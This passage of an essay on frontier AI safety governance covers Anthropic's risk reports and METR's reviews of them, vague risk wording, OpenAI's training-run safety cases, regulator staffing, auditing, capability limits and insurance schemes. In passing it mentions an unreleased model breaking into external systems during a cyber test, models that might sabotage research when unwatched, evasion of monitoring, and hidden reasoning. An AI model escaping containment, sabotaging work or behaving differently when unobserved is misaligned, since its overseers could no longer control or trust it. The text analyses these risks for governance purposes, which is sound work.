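Anthropic has since begun publishing these reports regularly. In the February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. Anthropic was already planning to revise this argument when METR finished reviewing it, so METR (2026) published one review of the existing text and another of the expected revision.

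METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its verdict of "very low" risk. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research long before it replaced researchers, which alone could contribute to a catastrophe. The review didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, because Anthropic's report didn't cover it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which also concerned Opus 4.6 but dealt with sabotage, was more favorable about the evidence and found it generally clear.

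The next report came out in August 2026 and ran to 186 pages. According to a commentary also called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Its rating for known chemical and biological weapons also worsened, after the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Any reassuring assessment the company gave during those months assumed that this safeguard was fully in place, when part of it was missing.

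Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be sceptical of such reports at first, because the company revealed alarming things it could have kept to itself.

Outside reviewers sometimes saw little more than the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR had far better access when it reviewed the section on automated research, and it questioned how Anthropic had described a number.

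### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic tracks the danger that AI will speed up AI research until nobody can keep up with the consequences. Its policy includes an early-warning threshold for this, and the most closely watched figure is a doubling of the pace of progress. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that progress had sped up significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

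*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The public sentence was true if the real figure was 1.97, but it would also have been true at 1.2, and readers would have drawn very different conclusions from the two figures. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that a description such as "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already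 crossed the early-warning threshold.

The estimate of 1.97 is 1.5 percent short of the threshold, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. METR made its own estimate for October from Anthropic's scores on a large set of benchmarks and got 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the team settled on about two but said 1.3 or three wouldn't have surprised them. As with the toy reactor that missed its target by 8 percent, a small change in an assumption determines whether the developer is over the threshold.

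Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was less cautious and said that Anthropic seems to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

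Readers can't check most of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This is a fair reason, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger from it. But outsiders have to take METR's word, and they can't easily challenge a safety argument that only one reviewer may read.

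### Before the training continues

OpenAI moved its safety argument to an earlier stage after an unreleased model got into external systems during an internal cyber test in the summer of 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

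On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for frontier training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings surprises.

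*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes what OpenAI's guidelines require. The documentation must cover the training, the sealed environment in which the model runs, and the monitoring. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety argument then looks for flaws in it and writes a "dissent report", which the training team has to answer. The argument goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run alone. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

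Several of these rules address failures seen in earlier industries. The dissent report directly addresses Leveson's complaint about confirmation bias. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run when someone finds a new flaw that invalidates the argument. Such a plan might have helped the Nimrod's operators. The automatic pause is probably the best of these ideas, because it works even when the people in charge aren't paying attention or would rather not know about a problem.

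Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so nobody outside the company can stop a run. OpenAI does want auditors to have enough access to check the argument, and it plans to publish the results of investigations into serious incidents. In late September, it was still putting the guidelines into practice. The guidelines also don't set a level of risk at which leaders should use their vetoes. Two conscientious executives could agree with every word of the same dissent report and still vote differently, because one tolerates a 1 in 100 chance of disaster and the other doesn't.

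### How low is very low?

Anthropic's verdicts have the same problem. It argued that each of the nine routes to sabotage contributed little risk, and METR agreed that this would make the total low. If the routes are separate and "little" means 1 in 1,000 for each, the total is about 1 in 111. If it means 1 in a million, the total is about 1 in 111,000. A reader could reasonably call either total "very low", though they differ by a factor of a thousand.

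People in other fields have noticed that such words are imprecise. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes a scale for its authors, on which "very unlikely" covers anything up to 10 percent. That range is sensible for a rainfall forecast, but for the loss of human control over AI, its upper limit would be ten million times the 1 in 100 million Russell asked for.

METR's 2025 review shows how ambiguous verbal risk ratings can be. In its summary, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was "low", but later in the review it agreed that the risk from internal use of Opus 4 was "very low". The second statement is narrower, so METR may have intended the distinction, or the change in wording may mean nothing. A year later, Anthropic raised its own misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" and presented the change as a real increase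 in risk, but readers could not tell whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

The verdicts also lack a time period. A reactor's limit applies to each year of operation, but "low" might refer to a model's whole life, the six months a report covers, or the time until the next release. Evan Hubinger can put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and consider current models low-risk without contradicting himself. But the official verdict doesn't show how much of that risk, if any, comes from those models.

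Developers have a decent reason to avoid probabilities, as Goemans and colleagues did in their template. Much of the evidence on sabotage supports little more than a guess. Giving a wide range would avoid most of this problem. If Anthropic wrote that "very low" meant between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per year, METR could reply that it would have guessed 1 in 1,000, and everyone would know they disagreed. Today, the two organisations can agree that a risk is "low" even if their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

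Vague wording is harder to excuse when the developer already has an estimate. In August 2026, Anthropic had an estimate of just under two and reasons to doubt it, but published "not yet by a factor of 2".

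## Who judges the evidence, and what follows when it falls short

METR could object to "not yet by a factor of 2" only because Anthropic had let it read the private report. A regulator needs a legal right to see the evidence, because it can't rely on being invited. It also needs staff who can judge whether the evidence is sound.

### Checking a number, challenging an argument

Suppose a developer uses importance sampling and reports that its model gives usable instructions for a nerve agent once in 10 million requests. To check this figure, a regulator would need the model's weights, the altered copy of the model used for the sampling, the list of prompts and the program that graded the answers. With these, a few good engineers could rerun the calculation. They could also reword the prompts, which changed one estimate for Phi-4 by a factor of 300 million. Without the weights, the regulator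 could do little more than check the arithmetic, even with a large staff.

Suppose the developer argues instead that nobody can get the instructions because a classifier screens every answer. An official would need experience to ask whether the classifier still works when the answer is in Welsh or in code. HSE's offshore assessors could raise objections like this because they understood gas fires. Most people who understand frontier models that well work for the developers.

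Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has the access and the staff to judge the evidence. It employs roughly 700 people to oversee about 35 licensed sites, or 20 per site, and an operator needs its permission to build or run a reactor. It also increases its scrutiny of sites that concern it. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) records that ONR put the Hartlepool power station under "significantly enhanced" attention and returned Devonport's naval dockyard to the routine level. Operators pay for most of this work through charges. ONR still reports a skills shortage across the industry.

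The EU AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models, make a developer reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

The office has far fewer people than ONR to use these powers. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that it had more than 140 staff before the powers took effect, with over 40 in its safety unit. If the safety unit were split among ten large developers, each would get about four people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that deal with compliance and with the most advanced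 models, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Senior technical posts have been particularly hard to fill, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The office does now have a chief scientific adviser and a panel of 60 outside experts.

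Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, probably the strongest such team in any government, but it needs developers' permission to test models and can't block a release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works through voluntary agreements. Congress allotted the center's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. At $250,000 each, 40 specialists would use up the full amount, leaving nothing for computing.

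### Anyone the developer lets in

Governments can draw on outside expertise by requiring developers to hire auditors, as Illinois will from 2028, but there is no settled definition of who qualifies as an AI auditor. Financial auditors must pass exams and hold a licence, while an AI auditor mostly needs a developer willing to grant access. The EU's Code of Practice says outside evaluators should know the hazard in question, have experience testing models and be able to keep information confidential. If a developer searches for such evaluators and finds none, the Code allows it to proceed without them.

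Weil (2026) reports in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that several American lawmakers want to license auditors. Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five organisations under a pilot scheme. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers who report to federal overseers.

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects that developers would still choose and pay the auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks shopped around for a credit-rating agency that would approve their securities, and agencies that needed the business had a reason to be lenient. The state could revoke a lax auditor's licence, but it would first have to recognise the laxity, and it would be relying on auditors because it lacked the expertise to do so.

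There are also few candidates. Ziosi and twelve co-authors wrote *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to implement California's AI law. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published it in November, one co-author had gone to Anthropic and another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of the project's advisers had joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but an auditor who might soon want a job at a developer has a reason to be lenient.

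### When nobody can meet the demand

Better auditors won't help if the evidence doesn't exist. Suppose a regulator adopts Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million per year for losing control of a model. By the rule of three, a developer relying on its record alone would need 300 million years of operation without an escape to show that it meets the limit. An honest developer would have to report that it can't rule out a risk of 1 in 50. If the regulator enforced the limit, no developer would get permission, and frontier AI would in effect be banned without legislators having voted for a ban.

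If the regulator backs down, someone will produce the required figure. A consultant might assume that the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of trying to escape, that the monitoring program misses 1 attempt in 1,000, and that the engineers miss 1 in 100 of those. Multiplying these gives exactly 1 in 100 million. All three numbers are guesses, and the safeguards are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation would still make the developer that admitted to 1 in 50 look two million times as dangerous as its rival.

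A demand for understanding can go wrong in the same two ways. A regulator might ask why a model that behaves well in tests won't sabotage research when it knows nobody is watching. No developer can explain this yet, so a strict regulator would refuse them all. A lenient one would accept several hundred pages about training methods, test scores and review meetings in which the missing explanation is easy to overlook, as the gaps were in the Nimrod aircraft's safety case.

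A developer whose evidence falls short can ask for permission for a narrower use that the evidence does support, such as running an agent on an isolated network. The regulator can then refuse the riskier uses without refusing the technology altogether. However, the riskier uses include some that developers want most, such as having AI do AI research.

### A ban until scientists agree

Some people would prefer a deliberate ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark co-founded, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Russell signed it, but saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban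 in the usual sense.

The best objection is that the condition of broad consensus might never be met, even if superintelligence could be made safe. Scientists learn about AI models largely by building and testing them, and a ban would prevent them from doing this with superintelligent systems. "Broad consensus" is also hard to define. Requiring 95 percent of researchers to agree would let a small group of pessimists prolong the ban indefinitely, while requiring 60 percent could let development start when two in five experts think it might kill everyone. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, months of paid argument barely changed participants' views.

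Supporters can reply that researchers would still have weaker models to study, and that deep disagreement about extinction risk is a good reason to wait. These arguments are convincing as long as every country waits. A government that suspects a rival of cheating would need a way to inspect the rival's data centres, and the one-sentence statement doesn't provide one.

### Limits that loosen

OpenAI wants developers to stop at agreed points instead. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In November 2026 he proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI to a stated standard. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's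 chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each one.

Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before it has had any reinforcement learning. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its loss is its average surprise at each token:

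L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2 means the model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. If Pachocki is using natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of almost exactly 2.

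This design avoids the hardest part of a risk target, which is estimating how likely a disaster is. A developer can measure its model's loss to several decimal places without that estimate. Developers use the loss to decide when to stop, and would continue once they had demonstrated that they understand the hazards.

However, it may be the wrong number. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, but pointed out that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples:

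| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Kaplan also worries that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, or put their effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Besides loss, he would track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

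Another difficulty, which Davidmanheim noticed, is that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, so their losses per token aren't directly comparable. If two models have a total surprise of 700 on the same passage, and one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses are 0.70 and 0.54, even though they predict the passage equally well. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to correct, and they are right, because you can divide by the number of characters instead.

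Deciding when to lift a limit will be harder. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, wrote that even if it is safe to resume, nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is. Developers that reached the limit would have to stop for years or accept weak evidence, and each would know what it was losing by waiting. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), commenting on their post in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a bit unfair to Pachocki, who wants a specific milestone for the first limit, but it will be hard to refute until OpenAI names a figure.

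### Safeguards whatever the estimate

A regulator could also skip the estimate and prescribe the safeguards. For example, it could order every large developer to test agents on an isolated network, log everything the agents do, and have two people approve any change that weakens a safeguard. An inspector can check compliance with such rules without being able to judge a safety case. Stein-Perlman's favourite policy, a cap on the computing power developers may use, is another such rule.

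Simple precautions may also reduce extreme risks more than one would expect. Weil argues that better security against theft, stronger containment and closer monitoring of agents would reduce both ordinary losses and catastrophes. He cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and attributes it to weakened safeguards and failed containment.

The rules will become outdated. For example, a rule requiring developers to monitor their models' written reasoning would have looked wise in 2024, but models increasingly reason in ways that their written output doesn't show, so a developer could comply fully and still learn less each year. Ziosi and her co-authors call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Giving each rule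 an expiry date would help, as long as somebody is ready to write its replacement.

### Pricing a disaster that hasn't happened

Weil would require every frontier developer to carry liability insurance, which would make insurers the judges of developers. Insurers would have reason to estimate the risk accurately, because they pay the claims if they underestimate it and lose the customer if they overestimate it. But insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there have been hardly any large AI losses.

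Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, thinks insurers could practise on invented disasters. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying an American exercise for terrorism. Once a year, the Treasury describes an attack in detail and insurers estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90 percent respond. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

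The exercise would force somebody to write the scenarios down. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that the main weakness of AI risk analysis is that analysts can't list the catastrophes they would assign probabilities to. The flood left out of the toy reactor analysis is an example of the same problem. A Treasury official who has to write a new AI disaster scenario every year might think of a few that the developers have missed, and governments could start on countermeasures even if the cost estimates were poor.

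But the insurers in this exercise estimate the size of a loss, not its probability. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. If such an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the fair annual premium is more than $240 million. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it is more than $2.4 million. Carpenter and his co-authors say that underwriting would reduce the weight given to the least plausible catastrophes, but this is doubtful if nobody has to estimate how likely they are.

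*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026), co-written with Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes that frontier AI developers insure each other through a mutual insurer that they own and that enforces safety standards, reviews incidents and pools money for safety research. According to the paper, ordinary lawsuits are too slow for this, and most end in a settlement between lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. Trout has a professional interest in the idea. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) lists him as a research fellow at a company that underwrites AI risks.

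Developers might join if the law made each of them liable for part of any catastrophe that another one caused. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes such a scheme and notes that many of the largest American law firms already insure each other, though they compete fiercely. A developer that has to pay for a rival's accident has good reason to watch that rival. But it also knows that the rival will later review the developer's own incidents, so the members could easily settle on low standards that suit them all.

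All these schemes underprice the largest disasters. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year. An insurer with only $10 billion in total can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year, and it will set a premium that reflects about a thousandth of the expected damage. Weil admits this, and would keep public oversight for the extreme risks that premiums miss. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Bonds would bring in more capital, but no investor has $10 trillion, and nobody could collect a payout after human extinction.

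### Who has to prove what

The policies differ most in what happens when the evidence is missing:

| Policy | Who has to convince whom | If nobody can convince anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Developers convince scientists and the public | Nobody builds superintelligence |
| Limits that loosen | Developers convince whoever enforces the limit | Development stops at the limit |
| Prescribed safeguards | The regulator convinces lawmakers that a rule is worthwhile | Development continues under the old rules |
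| Compulsory insurance | Developers convince an insurer | Premiums rise, or nobody offers cover |
| No special rules | Critics convince the government | Development continues |

Compulsory insurance could also become a ban if every insurer refused to sell a policy. Trout reports that some insurers have already begun excluding AI risks.

People who want developers to carry the burden of proof often rely on the precautionary argument. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, bases it on maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Regulating AI might at worst slow growth and delay cures, while leaving it alone might at worst lead to extinction. Under maximin, a government should therefore regulate, even if it doesn't know how likely either outcome is. Tokson points out that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without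 precise figures.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson answers that this would invalidate a massive share of existing law. He is probably right, but maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the least bad worst case, doesn't favour either regulating or not regulating if both could end in disaster. People can imagine a catastrophe from almost any technology, and also from regulating it, for instance if a hostile government builds superintelligence first.

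Tokson avoids some of this by applying maximin only where the risk of catastrophe is "nontrivial", but showing that it is requires at least a rough probability. He suggests multiplying the chances that AI becomes superhuman, that it is misaligned, and that it then destroys humanity. If each could be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, the product could range from 0.1 to 73 percent. He also relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the risk of extinction or something similar at 10 percent or more. The median estimate among AI experts in the forecasting tournament was 3 percent.

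Whether delaying advanced AI would save lives depends on these estimates of extinction risk, as a rough comparison shows. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 600,000 more deaths, about the number expected from a 1 in 13,000 chance of killing all eight billion people. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the AI experts' median estimate gives an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 2,600, and the superforecasters' gives about 1 in 20,000. If a year's delay removed a year's risk, it would save lives overall on the experts' estimate but lead to more deaths on the superforecasters'. Counting future generations would favour delay on both estimates.
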